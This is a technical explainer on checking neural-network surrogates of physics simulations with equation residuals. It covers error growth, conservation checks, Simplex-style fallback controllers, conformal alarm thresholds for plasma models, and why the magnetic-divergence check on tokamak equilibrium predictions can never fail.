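Suppose disturbances die out at a rate $\lambda$, so that an error $e$ loses the fraction $\lambda\,\Delta t$ of its size in a short time step $\Delta t$. Meanwhile, the network adds a new error of at most $\Delta t$ times the residual $r$:

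$$e_{\text{next}} \le (1-\lambda\,\Delta t)\,e + \Delta t\,r$$

The error stops growing when the loss, $\lambda\,\Delta t\,e$, equals the gain, $\Delta t\,r$, at $e = r/\lambda$. So $1/\lambda$ is the stability constant here. When the solver takes over, the gain drops to practically zero and only the loss remains. The table shows an example with a residual of 0.01 and a time step of 0.01.

| Damping rate $\lambda$ | Error while the network runs | Effect of ten solver steps on the existing error |
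|---|---|---|
| 2 | settles at 0.005 | falls by 18 percent |
| 0.1 | settles at 0.1 | falls by 1 percent |
| 0 | grows by 0.01 per unit of time, without limit | no change |
| −0.3 (disturbances grow) | grows exponentially | rises by 3 percent |

For heat on a ring, $\lambda$ is $4\pi^2$ times the material's diffusivity, divided by the square of the ring's length. If the ring is ten times as long, $\lambda$ is 100 times smaller, and the same residual allows an error 100 times larger.

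Roy and colleagues prove a much looser bound than $r/\lambda$. The program monitors the running average, which can lag far behind the latest residual, so the proof guarantees only that the error stays below the threshold divided by $a\lambda$. With a threshold of 0.1, $\lambda = 2$ and $a = 0.01$, this bound is 5, which is too large to be useful for a solution with values around 1. The evidence that the error stays moderate therefore comes mainly from the tests, while the proof shows why switching to the solver helps.

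### The error that damping never removes

Even the loose bound covers only the error with its mean removed. Heat spreads around the ring but does not leave it. If the network makes the whole ring 1 degree too warm, diffusion cannot remove the surplus because it is the same everywhere. The solver preserves it too, because it conserves heat. The bound on the full error therefore has a second term, which adds up the residual's mean from every network step and is not limited by damping.

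A separate check on the total heat would catch this error and measure it exactly. The ring has no inflow or outflow, so its total heat must stay at its known starting value. If the mean temperature has risen by 1 degree, the mean error is 1 degree. This is a rare case in which a program can calculate part of the error, not just a residual, without the true state. Subtracting 1 degree everywhere removes the mean error, and diffusion damps the rest.

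The running average cannot do this because it uses the size of the residual and ignores its sign. A surplus of 0.001 at every step, which accumulates, gets the same score as alternating surpluses and deficits of 0.001, which cancel out.

Of the six test equations, Cahn–Hilliard is an obvious candidate for such a check because it conserves the total amount of each material. The heat conduction test has less need for one because its surfaces stay at zero temperature and let surplus heat escape. In a plant with inflows and outflows, the check needs measurements of those flows, as it did for the water tanks.

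### Weak damping, chaos and a solver that never rests

A wave that travels without changing shape, like the one in Patel's tests, has no damping. In chaotic systems, small disturbances grow exponentially. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, puts the growth rate for the atmosphere at 0.2 to 0.4 per day, so a small error doubles every two to three days. At 0.3 per day, an error grows about 20-fold in ten days. A solver that takes over mid-forecast amplifies the existing error at the same rate, and it can only stop the network from adding more. Roy and colleagues leave chaotic systems to future work.

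Duraisamy tested learned simulators on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional example of chaos, and found that their errors typically grew a few times faster than chaos alone would explain. Short solver runs can still help because they restore the fine detail that networks tend to smooth away. Duraisamy suggests a rising residual as one signal for when to start them. Whether such a scheme can provably limit the error over long periods is an open question.

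New measurements are a more dependable remedy. Weather forecasters regularly correct their models with observations, and a controller that measures the plant in every cycle, like the laser controller, gets a similar correction. The danger is greatest when a planner predicts far ahead or when no sensor measures the quantity that matters.

Another option is to discard the whole simulation. In *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), the network predicts the final state in one step and estimates its own error. When the estimate is high, the conventional solver computes the case from the original starting state, so the network's error does not carry over. By default, this happens in about a quarter of cases.

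Running a learned network with a solver on standby can also take longer than running the solver alone. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation, the network replaced only one calculation, the exchange between neutrinos and matter in each grid cell. A gate sent a cell to the exact solver whenever the cell's state was too far from the training data. The simulation soon reached states unlike any in that data, so the gate sent at least about 97 percent of cells to the solver. The whole run took 4 to 6 percent longer than it would have without the network.

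Thümmler and Kuroda give a formula for the break-even point. If the network costs a fraction $c$ of the solver's time and the check costs a fraction $g$, the scheme saves time only if the solver's share of the work stays below

$$\frac{1-g-c}{1-c}$$

With $c = 0.17$ and $g = 0.39$, the limit was 53 percent. For Roy and colleagues' Navier–Stokes example, the same formula gives a limit above 99.9 percent, because the network and the score need almost no computation compared with the solver.

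Another of Thümmler and Kuroda's runs shows that a small bias can ruin a long simulation. The exact solver handled 99.88 percent of the cells and the run never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the density at the star's centre was 19.9 percent too low. The error grew linearly, as it would under a constant bias without damping. The gate detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.996, but its AUROC was only 0.66 for the small errors that caused the drift. Checking conserved totals would probably not have solved the problem either, because about three-quarters of the network's bias was beyond what such a correction could remove.

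### When the alarm sounds before a deadline

Like the heat solver in the laser study, the Navier–Stokes solver would be too slow as a fallback for a fast controller. The network takes about 6 milliseconds per step and the solver about 10 seconds, so a ten-step handover would take about 100 seconds. Sometimes a single solver iteration can repair the output well enough, as on power grids. Otherwise, the controller needs a way to keep the plant safe without an accurate prediction.

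The Simplex architecture combines two controllers and a monitor. A high-performance controller, which may rely on a neural network, normally runs the plant. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, takes over when the monitor finds that the plant is approaching a dangerous state. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

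The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose tank A from the earlier example overflows at 1,200 kg, and the simple controller's only action is to close the inlet valve, which takes 5 seconds. In the worst case, the outlet is blocked and 10 kg/s is flowing in. Up to 25 kg enters while the valve closes, and if the monitor reads the level every 2 seconds, up to 20 kg can enter between readings. The monitor therefore has to switch once the level reads 1,155 kg. This limit depends on a working level gauge, which the operators at Texas City did not have.

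The limit also determines how the controller should respond when the residual check rejects a prediction. If tank A holds 1,040 kg, the level will take at least 11.5 seconds to reach 1,155 kg, so the controller can leave the valves as they are and run the solver, provided the solver finishes in that time. At 1,150 kg, the controller should switch at once.

Leaving the valves alone is an example of holding the last safe command. This works if the plant changes little while the solver runs, but fails if the plant is unstable or conditions are changing quickly. For example, holding the laser's power constant as the beam enters a sharp corner would probably overheat the steel.

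Slowing down is another way to gain time. A vehicle at half speed covers half the distance while the solver runs and needs about a quarter of the braking distance. Some plants can't slow down safely. An aircraft needs speed to stay in the air, and a chemical reaction may keep releasing heat.

A fighter jet about to hit the ground can't avoid the crash by holding its course or stopping. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It entered the fleet in 2014 and had saved 13 pilots by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system contains no neural network, and the pilot acts as the high-performance controller. To avoid interrupting the mission, the system waits until after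 a pilot would normally have pulled up. It can wait that long because the recovery manoeuvre is so strong.

The monitor must switch earlier, and will interrupt the main controller more often, if the fallback is weaker or the estimate of what it can recover from is more cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using several fallback controllers and working out during operation which states each can recover from.

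Intervention can also be gradual. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16. Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and checks that the aircraft would stay within all limits and end in a safe condition. As the margin shrinks, it mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

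Those flights had a human pilot in control. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration with a neural network instead, in which several different monitors kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft to simulate the backup manoeuvre. Using the main controller's learned simulator for this would be risky, because an error that makes a dangerous command look safe could also make the recovery look possible. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) lists independence among the conditions that a Simplex system depends on, along with what the monitor covers, how fast it switches and what the fallback can do. A conservation check is partly independent of the simulator because it uses the equations and not the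 training data, but both may rely on the same sensors. As with the shut valve on tank B, a mismatch does not reveal its cause, so the fallback has to work whichever part is at fault.

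## Fusion plasma: which law catches which error, and where to set the alarm

The airfoil check merged its three residuals into one score. Keeping them separate gives more information, because the pattern of alarms can show which variable is wrong. Plasma suits this approach because it obeys more laws than air does. It is a gas hot enough that electrons have separated from their atoms, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. A tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls.

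*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) checks neural operators for waves, fluids and plasma against the governing equations. Its main plasma network learned from simulations of the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard test in which smooth swirls of plasma become turbulent. In each cell of a two-dimensional grid, the network predicts the density $\rho$, the pressure $P$, and two components each of the velocity $\mathbf{v}$ and the magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$.

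### Five laws, four variables

The check uses the equations of ideal magnetohydrodynamics, which treat plasma as a fluid with perfect conductivity and no viscosity:

- **Mass:** $\partial_t \rho + \nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{v}) = 0$. The density in a cell changes only by what flows in or out.
- **Momentum:** $\rho\,(\partial_t \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{\mu_0}(\nabla\times\mathbf{B})\times\mathbf{B} - \nabla P$. Only magnetic forces and pressure differences accelerate the plasma. The constant $\mu_0$ sets the strength of the magnetic force.
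- **Energy:** $\frac{d}{dt}(P/\rho^\gamma) = 0$. Plasma heats up when it contracts and cools when it expands, and exchanges no other heat. The derivative follows a moving parcel of plasma, so it depends on the velocity too. The exponent $\gamma$ is a constant.
- **Induction:** $\partial_t \mathbf{B} = \nabla\times(\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B})$. The moving plasma carries the magnetic field along with it.
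- **Zero divergence:** $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{B} = 0$. The magnetic field has no sources or sinks.

The program computes a separate residual for each law. The table lists the variables that each law contains.

| Law | Density | Velocity | Pressure | Magnetic field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | yes | yes | – | – |
| Momentum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Induction | – | yes | – | yes |
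| Zero divergence | – | – | – | yes |

An error in the pressure alone can raise only the momentum and energy alarms, while an error in the magnetic field can raise the momentum, induction and divergence alarms. Each variable has a different set of alarms, so when only one variable is wrong, the alarms raised can identify it. Gopakumar and colleagues point out that the five residuals can be used in this way.

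Engineers diagnose faults in machines with the same kind of table, called a fault-signature table, which has one row per check and one column per fault. A fault is detectable if its column has at least one mark, and engineers can tell two faults apart if their columns differ. In the two-tank example, the mass of A appears in A's balance and in the flow law, the mass of B appears only in B's balance, and the transfer appears in all three.

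The table is less reliable for inferring which variable is wrong from the alarms. An alarm means that at least one variable in that law is wrong, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that they are all right. Suppose the predicted density is 10 percent too high everywhere. Every term of the mass equation grows by 10 percent, so the equation still balances. The ratio $P/\rho^\gamma$ changes by the same factor everywhere, so it stays constant along the flow. Only the momentum alarm sounds, which matches none of the columns. Taking the lack of mass and energy alarms as proof that the density is right would rule out the only variable that is wrong.

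Machine faults, such as a stuck valve or a drifting meter, often occur one at a time, but a network computes all its outputs from the same internal layers, so its errors are likely to affect several variables at once. Errors in density and pressure raise the same alarms as an error in density alone, and errors in density and magnetic field can raise all five. Gopakumar and colleagues report how many residuals stay within their limits, not how often the pattern of alarms identifies the right variable. The pattern still suggests which prediction to compare with a measurement first.

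### Predictions that pass all five checks

The airfoil check had three equations for four unknowns in each cell, so errors in eddy viscosity could mask errors in velocity. The plasma check has seven equations for six unknowns, since momentum and induction each have two components. A uniform shift in pressure, which the airfoil check could not detect, also violates the energy law wherever the plasma contracts or expands. But a prediction can still satisfy all seven equations exactly while describing a plasma under different conditions from the real one.

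The simplest example is a uniform plasma at rest, which scores exactly zero on all five laws, as the uniform wind did in the airfoil check. A network that returned this state for every input would get a perfect score.

A realistic-looking prediction can also be wrong and still pass the conservation checks. For example, a prediction could match a correct simulation in velocity but have a magnetic field 10 percent too low and density and pressure 19 percent too low. The magnetic force depends on the square of the field, and 0.9 squared is 0.81, so every term in the momentum equation shrinks by 19 percent. The other four equations also balance. The prediction is a correct evolution from the wrong initial state, and a controller that has to keep the pressure below a limit would receive a value 19 percent too low.

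The remedy is to compare the first predicted state with the initial state the network received, and to do the same at the boundaries. Gopakumar and colleagues left boundary conditions out of their main tests but describe how to add both checks. Neither check helps if a faulty instrument supplied the initial state. A small bias at each step of a long simulation could also lead to the same 19 percent error while the residual stays small throughout.

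### A threshold from the network's own residuals

Conformal prediction usually sets a threshold by comparing past predictions with known answers. Gopakumar and colleagues avoid the need for answers, because the exact solution has a residual of zero whatever it looks like. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw new initial states from the range in which the network will operate, and run the network on them.
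2. Compute the size of the residual for each prediction. These are the calibration scores.
3. Sort the $n$ scores. For an alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm when the score of a new prediction exceeds the threshold.

With 99 scores and an alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the new prediction is exchangeable with the calibration predictions, meaning that shuffling it among them would make no difference. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 percent probability of landing in the top ten and exceeding the threshold. This holds for any network and any distribution of residuals. For the earlier robot example, with 600 scores and an alarm rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives the 571st smallest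 score.

The 10 percent alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The alarm rate of a threshold set from 99 scores usually lies between about 4 and 16 percent, and with 9,999 scores that range narrows to about 9.4 to 10.6 percent.

Applying the procedure to each cell and time step separately gives a map of where a prediction breaks the laws unusually badly. But each cell then has its own 10 percent alarm rate, so a typical prediction on a grid of 4,096 cells would have about 410 alarms. The map shows where to look for errors, but its alarms are not a reason to reject the prediction.

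To accept or reject a whole prediction, Gopakumar and colleagues divide each cell's residual by the standard deviation of the calibration residuals in that cell, and use the largest ratio as the score. If a cell near a shock has a standard deviation of 5 and a residual of 6, and a quiet cell has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a residual of 0.4, the ratios are 1.2 and 4. The quiet cell sets the score although its residual is 15 times smaller. Without the division, cells near shocks would set the score in nearly every case.

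### What the guarantee covers

Gopakumar and colleagues compared their method with other ways of estimating uncertainty. The table shows some of their results for the plasma network at a target coverage of 95 percent. Coverage is the share of cases that fall inside the band. The times include any sampling, solver runs and calibration.

| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, unfamiliar conditions | Time |
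|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout of network units | 41% | 17% | 240 s |
| Disagreement among several networks | 78% | 40% | 235 s |
| Conformal prediction on true errors | 95.6% | 95.6% | 40,042 s |
| Conformal prediction on residuals | 95.5% | 95.7% | 482 s |

Using residuals was 83 times faster than using true errors because it needed no new solver runs. However, its 95.5 percent coverage is the share of predictions whose residuals were below the alarm threshold, which doesn't measure how close the predictions were to the truth. For the other three methods, coverage is the share of cases where the true solution lies inside a band around the prediction.

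Under unfamiliar conditions, the network's mean squared error was about 21 times larger, yet the coverage hardly changed. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated and tested each threshold under the same range of conditions, so the threshold could rise along with the residuals. A uniformly poor network therefore gets the same alarm rate as a good one, but a wider band, and they recommend using the band's width as a sign of quality. For a controller, it would be safer to keep the threshold calibrated under familiar conditions, so that alarms become more frequent when the network gets worse.

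The guarantee would hold even if the equations contained a mistake. The paper prints the momentum equation with the two factors of the magnetic force swapped, which reverses the force. A check programmed that way would assign a large residual to a perfect prediction, but the threshold would rise to match, and 95 percent of the residuals would still pass.

The guarantee also does not limit the share of wrong predictions that the check accepts. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 predictions are badly wrong. At a 10 percent alarm rate, the check rejects about 100 predictions, and the guarantee holds whether those include all 50 or none. A random score would also satisfy it. The check is useful only if large residuals correlate with large errors, which researchers have to establish separately, as the airfoil study did.

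The same ranking argument can limit how often the check accepts bad predictions. A designer can compare many predictions with a conventional solver's results, keep 99 that turn out to be unacceptable, and set the threshold at their 10th smallest score. A new bad prediction of the same kind then has a 10 percent chance of scoring below the threshold and passing the check. The guarantee covers only the kinds of failure in the collection. If the residual is a poor indicator of error, the threshold will be so low that the check rejects many good predictions.

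### Alarms at control speed

If an alarm flags one prediction in ten, a designer can rerun the flagged cases. A controller that checks 1,000 predictions per second would get 100 alarms per second at that rate, nearly all of them probably false.

Suppose the controller can tolerate one false alarm per million checks. The position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ must not exceed $n$, so $n+1$ must be at least $1/\alpha$, which requires at least 999,999 calibration scores. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score. The controller would still get a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average during normal operation.

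Computing a million scores may be feasible without a solver. Gopakumar and colleagues estimate derivatives by sliding a small template of weights across the grid, an operation that machine-learning software is highly optimised for. In their test, this was 1,000 times faster than an ordinary finite-difference program.

The bigger problem is that a high residual at one step is usually followed by a high residual at the next. A million scores from 1,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each may therefore hold little more information than 1,000 independent scores. For the same reason, waiting for three alarms in a row does not reduce the alarm rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, as it would if the steps were independent.

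One solution is to give each simulation a single score, the highest it reaches. If the threshold is the largest of these scores across 999 simulations, at most about one new simulation in 1,000 would trigger an alarm. The whole-prediction score already works this way, because it is the largest ratio over all cells and time steps.

However, this only covers simulations of the same length as those in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier, 2026) lists the work of Gopakumar's group among the methods that fail beyond that time span. A plasma or fluid changes over time, so its later states no longer resemble the calibration states.

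Their analysis shows that the guarantee can disappear quickly on a fine grid. In one example, a field starts as independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell, then drifts upwards at a constant rate. If it has drifted by 0.1 since calibration, a 90 percent guarantee falls, by Stiller and colleagues' formula, to about 84 percent for one cell, 38 percent for 100 cells, and zero for 1,000 cells. Each cell has hardly changed, but the change in the whole field is easier to detect with more cells. Actual coverage can be better than the guarantee, and the guarantee falls less when neighbouring cells vary together. Stiller and colleagues recommend applying the method to a coarse grid or a small region. The guarantee should also weaken less for a single residual score, because the score's distribution cannot shift more than that of the field it is computed from.

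They also restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one. Their version consistently reached its 90 percent target on simulated data and on three sets of measurements, including temperatures in Lake Maggiore. The proof applies only to linear equations, which excludes magnetohydrodynamics. When the current state is too different from the calibration data, the threshold becomes infinite and a residual check would never raise an alarm, so a controller would have to treat an infinite threshold as an alarm.

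### Plasma blobs in a tokamak

Gopakumar and colleagues also tried the method on a problem closer to a real reactor, the motion of an unconfined blob of plasma, and on magnetic equilibrium. The blob's own pressure drives it outwards until it hits the reactor wall. An existing neural operator predicts how its density, temperature and electric potential evolve. The operator was trained on simulations from JOREK, a conventional plasma code, and runs about a million times faster.

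The check used only the temperature equation, because it contains all three variables. This helps detect errors, but a single alarm cannot show which variable is wrong. Gopakumar and colleagues compared maps of the temperature error and the residual, and judged that the residual captures the error "relatively well". They compared the maps by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the rank correlations for airfoils.

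They propose running JOREK wherever the check rejects a prediction. The most practical benefit of a conformal threshold may be that it fixes in advance how much computing this takes. If the check rejects 10 percent of cases and each needs a full JOREK run, the combination can be at most ten times faster than JOREK alone, however fast the network is. JOREK is too slow to be a fallback for a controller, because a prediction that takes the network a millisecond would take JOREK about 17 minutes.

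The method also works only on regular grids with fixed spacing, whereas many engineering simulations use irregular meshes. Finite differences raise the residual floor. The guarantee still holds, because the calibration scores have the same floor, but the band becomes wider, so a real violation of the same size as the finite-difference error can pass unnoticed.

### From the residual to the physical variables

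Gopakumar and colleagues' bounds apply to the residual, not to the temperature or density. They explain that converting them into bounds on those quantities means propagating a whole set of possible residuals back through the equations, which takes a lot of computation or requires approximations. *NeuroForge* describes this step as an open problem. An operator needs to know how far off the temperature might be, and a bound on the residual does not provide that.

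Stability constants offer one route. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) bounds the error in the solution by

$$C_1\,\varepsilon_1 + C_2\,\varepsilon_2 + C_3\,\varepsilon_3$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ bounds the residual, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ bound the mismatches at the boundary and in the initial state, and each $C$ is a stability constant. The uniform plasma at rest no longer passes, because its residual is zero but its $\varepsilon_3$ is large. The constants must be derived for each equation and can be enormous. If disturbances grow at a rate $\lambda$ for a time $T$, $C_3$ is about $e^{\lambda T}$. For $\lambda T = 10$, a mismatch of 0.001 in the initial state gives a bound of 22. This problem is likely to occur in turbulent plasma.

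*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) proves that the answer of a network trained to minimise the residual approaches the true solution as the residual shrinks to zero, provided that the answers stay within a compact set. Roughly, this means they cannot develop ever finer wiggles. The theorem also yields explicit error bounds.

A program can also estimate the error itself instead of bounding it. In the notation of the airfoil check, the residual is approximately $r^* + Le$. If the floor $r^*$ is zero, solving $Le = R(\hat u)$ estimates the error in every variable and cell. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) uses this single correction step and proves how accurate it is when the prediction is already close enough to the solution. Each prediction requires solving one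 large system of linear equations. If the floor is not zero, the estimate is wrong. In the one-number airfoil example, it would be 0.2 for a perfect prediction.

The remaining route uses true solutions for calibration. Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, take it because they consider residuals unable to provide statistically meaningful bounds on the error. Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, combines the two by using the residual to set the width of the band. The band around a prediction $f$ is

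$$f \pm q\,(1 + \lambda |R|)$$

where $R$ is the residual at that point, $\lambda$ now sets how much the residual counts, and $q$ comes from 200 solved cases. With $q = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the band is ±0.01 where the residual is zero and ±0.04 where it is 3.

These bands contained the true value 89 to 91 percent of the time in six test problems, against a target of 90 percent. Their widths were informative only where the residual and the error rose together. For a bending beam, the residual and the error were nearly unrelated, and the band had almost the same width everywhere. For two-dimensional heat conduction, they were negatively related, so the band was widest where the error tended to be small. Overall coverage was about 91 percent in both cases, so it is a poor test of whether the residual tracks the error.

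Chin also tested feeding one network's output into another. A thermal network predicted the temperature inside a solid, and a structural network used it to predict how far the material would move. The structural network's bands contained the true value 84.9 percent of the time when it received true temperatures, but only 26.7 percent of the time when it received predicted ones. Random noise of the same size as the thermal network's errors reduced coverage far less, because the real errors are concentrated in particular regions. A plasma network that supplies another model could cause the same failure, so the second model's threshold should come from calibration runs in which it receives the first network's predictions.

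## Magnetic equilibrium in a tokamak: a divergence check that no prediction can fail

Of the five plasma laws, zero divergence is the simplest to check because it involves only the magnetic field. The vortex network predicted the field's two components separately, so a bad prediction could break the law. Networks for tokamak control usually predict a single quantity from which a program calculates the field, and the divergence check then passes whatever the network predicts.

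### The magnetic shape of the plasma

A tokamak's controllers adjust the currents in its magnet coils to hold the plasma in shape, usually a tall D in cross-section. The shape affects how the plasma touches the wall, how well it keeps its heat and how close it is to instability. The shape is naturally unstable, so the controllers have to correct it constantly. In equilibrium reconstruction, a program calculates the shape from the readings of sensors around the vessel, which measure the magnetic field outside the plasma.

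Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model* that the real-time reconstruction program at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, takes up to 0.5 milliseconds. TCV's shape controller runs 1,000 times per second, and the controller that stops the plasma from drifting up or down runs 10,000 times per second. Merging the two controllers would require a reconstruction every 0.1 milliseconds. Their network, trained on about 10,000 TCV discharges (single runs of the machine), takes 0.078 milliseconds, and a smaller version takes 0.020.

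A tokamak looks nearly the same from every side, so a map over the distance $R$ from its central axis and the height $Z$ is enough to describe it. The quantity on the map is the flux function $\psi(R,Z)$. It is proportional to the amount of magnetic field that passes through a horizontal disc of radius $R$, centred on the axis at height $Z$. Field lines stay on surfaces of constant $\psi$, so the contours of $\psi$ show the shape of the plasma, and its edge is the outermost closed contour. The slopes of $\psi$, written $\partial_R\psi$ in the $R$ direction and $\partial_Z\psi$ in the $Z$ direction, give the field in the plane of the map:

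$$B_R = -\frac{\partial_Z\psi}{R}, \qquad B_Z = \frac{\partial_R\psi}{R}$$

In equilibrium, magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure everywhere. The Grad–Shafranov equation expresses this balance in terms of $\psi$:

$$\partial_R^2\psi - \frac{\partial_R\psi}{R} + \partial_Z^2\psi = -\mu_0 R^2\,p'(\psi) - F(\psi)\,F'(\psi)$$

Here $\partial_R^2$ and $\partial_Z^2$ are second derivatives, and a prime marks a rate of change with $\psi$. The left side measures how $\psi$ curves, which is proportional to the electric current flowing the long way around the ring because currents create magnetic fields. The right side is the current that force balance requires. Its first term comes from the pressure $p$, which is constant along each contour. Where the pressure drops from one contour to the next, a magnetic force has to hold the plasma in, and that force needs a current. In the second term,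 $F$ is $R$ times the magnetic field that runs the long way around. $F$ changes between contours where currents flow the short way around the ring, and those currents also contribute to the magnetic force. The equation does not determine the functions $p(\psi)$ and $F(\psi)$, called profiles, so they must be supplied separately.

### Why the divergence is always zero

In *Towards Data-Efficient Cross-Device Generalization of Grad-Shafranov Equilibria*, Yoo, Howes and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural operator to predict $\psi$ on five tokamak shapes. They then adapted them to three new shapes, using 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of each. Four of the five types were faster than the conventional calculation, and with 1,000 examples the best type had an average error below 2 percent.

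Yoo and colleagues also calculated the field from each predicted $\psi$ and measured its divergence, which was around $10^{-8}$. They never trained the networks to keep it small, so they present the result as evidence that the predictions are physically consistent. But substituting the two formulas for the field into the divergence gives

$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{B} = \frac{\partial_R(R B_R)}{R} + \partial_Z B_Z = -\frac{\partial_R\partial_Z\psi}{R} + \frac{\partial_Z\partial_R\psi}{R} = 0$$

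The two terms cancel because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. Yoo and colleagues note that this holds for any twice-differentiable $\psi$, but they still treat the score as an independent measure of quality.

Two made-up functions pass the check even though neither has the closed contours needed to confine a plasma. For $\psi = R^2Z$, the field is $B_R = -R$ and $B_Z = 2Z$, and the two terms of the divergence are −2 and +2. For $\psi = R^4$, the field is $B_R = 0$ and $B_Z = 4R^2$, and both terms are zero.

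The two terms of the divergence still cancel when a computer works with values on a grid. For example, four grid values might be 2 and 9 in the bottom row and 3 and 7 in the top row. Subtracting left from right in each row gives 7 and 4, and subtracting the bottom result from the top one gives −3. Subtracting bottom from top in each column gives 1 and −2, and subtracting left from right again gives −3. The two terms are this number with opposite signs. Computers round each intermediate result, which leaves a tiny remainder, but its size depends on the rounding and the grid, not on whether $\psi$ is right, so a grid of random numbers would also pass the check.

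The results of Yoo and colleagues fit this. The table lists some of their divergence scores next to the same networks' errors in $\psi$.

| Network | New shape | Examples | Divergence (× 10⁻⁸) | Error in $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (Sp²GNO) | Spheromak | 10 | 5.2 | 29.4% |
| Graph-based (Sp²GNO) | Spheromak | 100 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Graph-based (Sp²GNO) | Spheromak | 1,000 | 30.6 | 3.7% |
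| Graph-based (Sp²GNO) | KSTAR | 10 | 1.1 | 42.5% |
| NOMAD | Spheromak | 10 | 8.5 | 34.1% |
| NOMAD | Spheromak | 1,000 | 8.4 | 4.3% |
| Wavelet-based (WNO) | D3D-ITER | 10 | 7.0 | 22.7% |
| Wavelet-based (WNO) | D3D-ITER | 1,000 | 9.2 | 1.7% |

The divergence score does not separate accurate networks from inaccurate ones. Across all 45 combinations of network, shape and number of examples, the graph-based network had the seven lowest divergences but the highest average error. An alarm set at $10^{-7}$ would have rejected one case, with an error of 3.7 percent, and accepted another with an error of 42.5 percent. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the score is a useful proxy for quality. They cite the graph-based network's high score on the spheromak as an example, but that score came from the version of the network that was most accurate for that shape.

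### A check that can fail

Substituting the predicted $\psi$ into the Grad–Shafranov equation gives a residual that depends on the prediction. Yoo and colleagues used Solov'ev solutions, a family of exact solutions in which $p$ and $F^2$ change linearly with $\psi$. In scaled units, the right side of the equation is $aR^2 + b$, where $a$ comes from the pressure, $b$ comes from $F$, and $a + b = 1$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the right side is $R^2$. The left side is 0 for $\psi = R^2Z$ and $8R^2$ for $\psi = R^4$, so both functions fail, with residuals of $-R^2$ and $7R^2$. Yoo and colleagues could have run this test on every network in the study, because the program already had the predicted $\psi$ and the constants.

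Gopakumar and colleagues used this residual in a study of where to place a tokamak's coils. They trained a network on 512 conventional simulations to predict $\psi$ from the coil positions, with the coil currents fixed. The network was 10,000 times faster than the solver. They then computed the Grad–Shafranov residual for new coil positions, set a conformal threshold as for the vortex, and proposed discarding designs that exceed it. They report that the expected share of residuals falls within the threshold, but that does not show that the network's predictions are wrong for the discarded designs.

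The residual can also raise alarms over harmless errors, because it contains second derivatives. Suppose the predicted $\psi$ has a ripple that repeats every 0.1 units of distance and is 0.0001 high, less than 1 percent of the range of $\psi$ across a typical plasma in these units. Each derivative multiplies the ripple's height by about 63, so the left side of the equation is off by up to 0.4, while the right side is about 1. A controller that needs only the plasma's edge could still use this prediction. Grandin and colleagues likewise found much larger errors in the current, which depends on second derivatives, than in $\psi$, though they also gave the current less weight in training.

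### Errors that the force balance hides

Adding $cR^2$ to $\psi$, for constant $c$, does not change the left side of the equation, because the first two terms change by $2c$ and $-2c$. With linear profiles the right side does not change either, so the residual stays the same. The extra term represents a uniform vertical field, which shifts the plasma sideways. The function $\psi = R^4/8$ also satisfies the example equation exactly but has no closed contours. Catching these errors requires the conditions at the edge of the map, such as the known coil currents.

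Errors in the profiles are harder to catch. Near the centre of the plasma, a contour might span $R$ from 0.95 to 1.05. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the right side runs from 0.90 to 1.10. Halving the pressure term and compensating with the $F$ term gives $0.5R^2 + 0.5$, which runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The pressure gradient is then half its true value, but the required current changes by at most about 5 percent. The two terms are easier to tell apart on outer contours, which cover a wider range of $R$.

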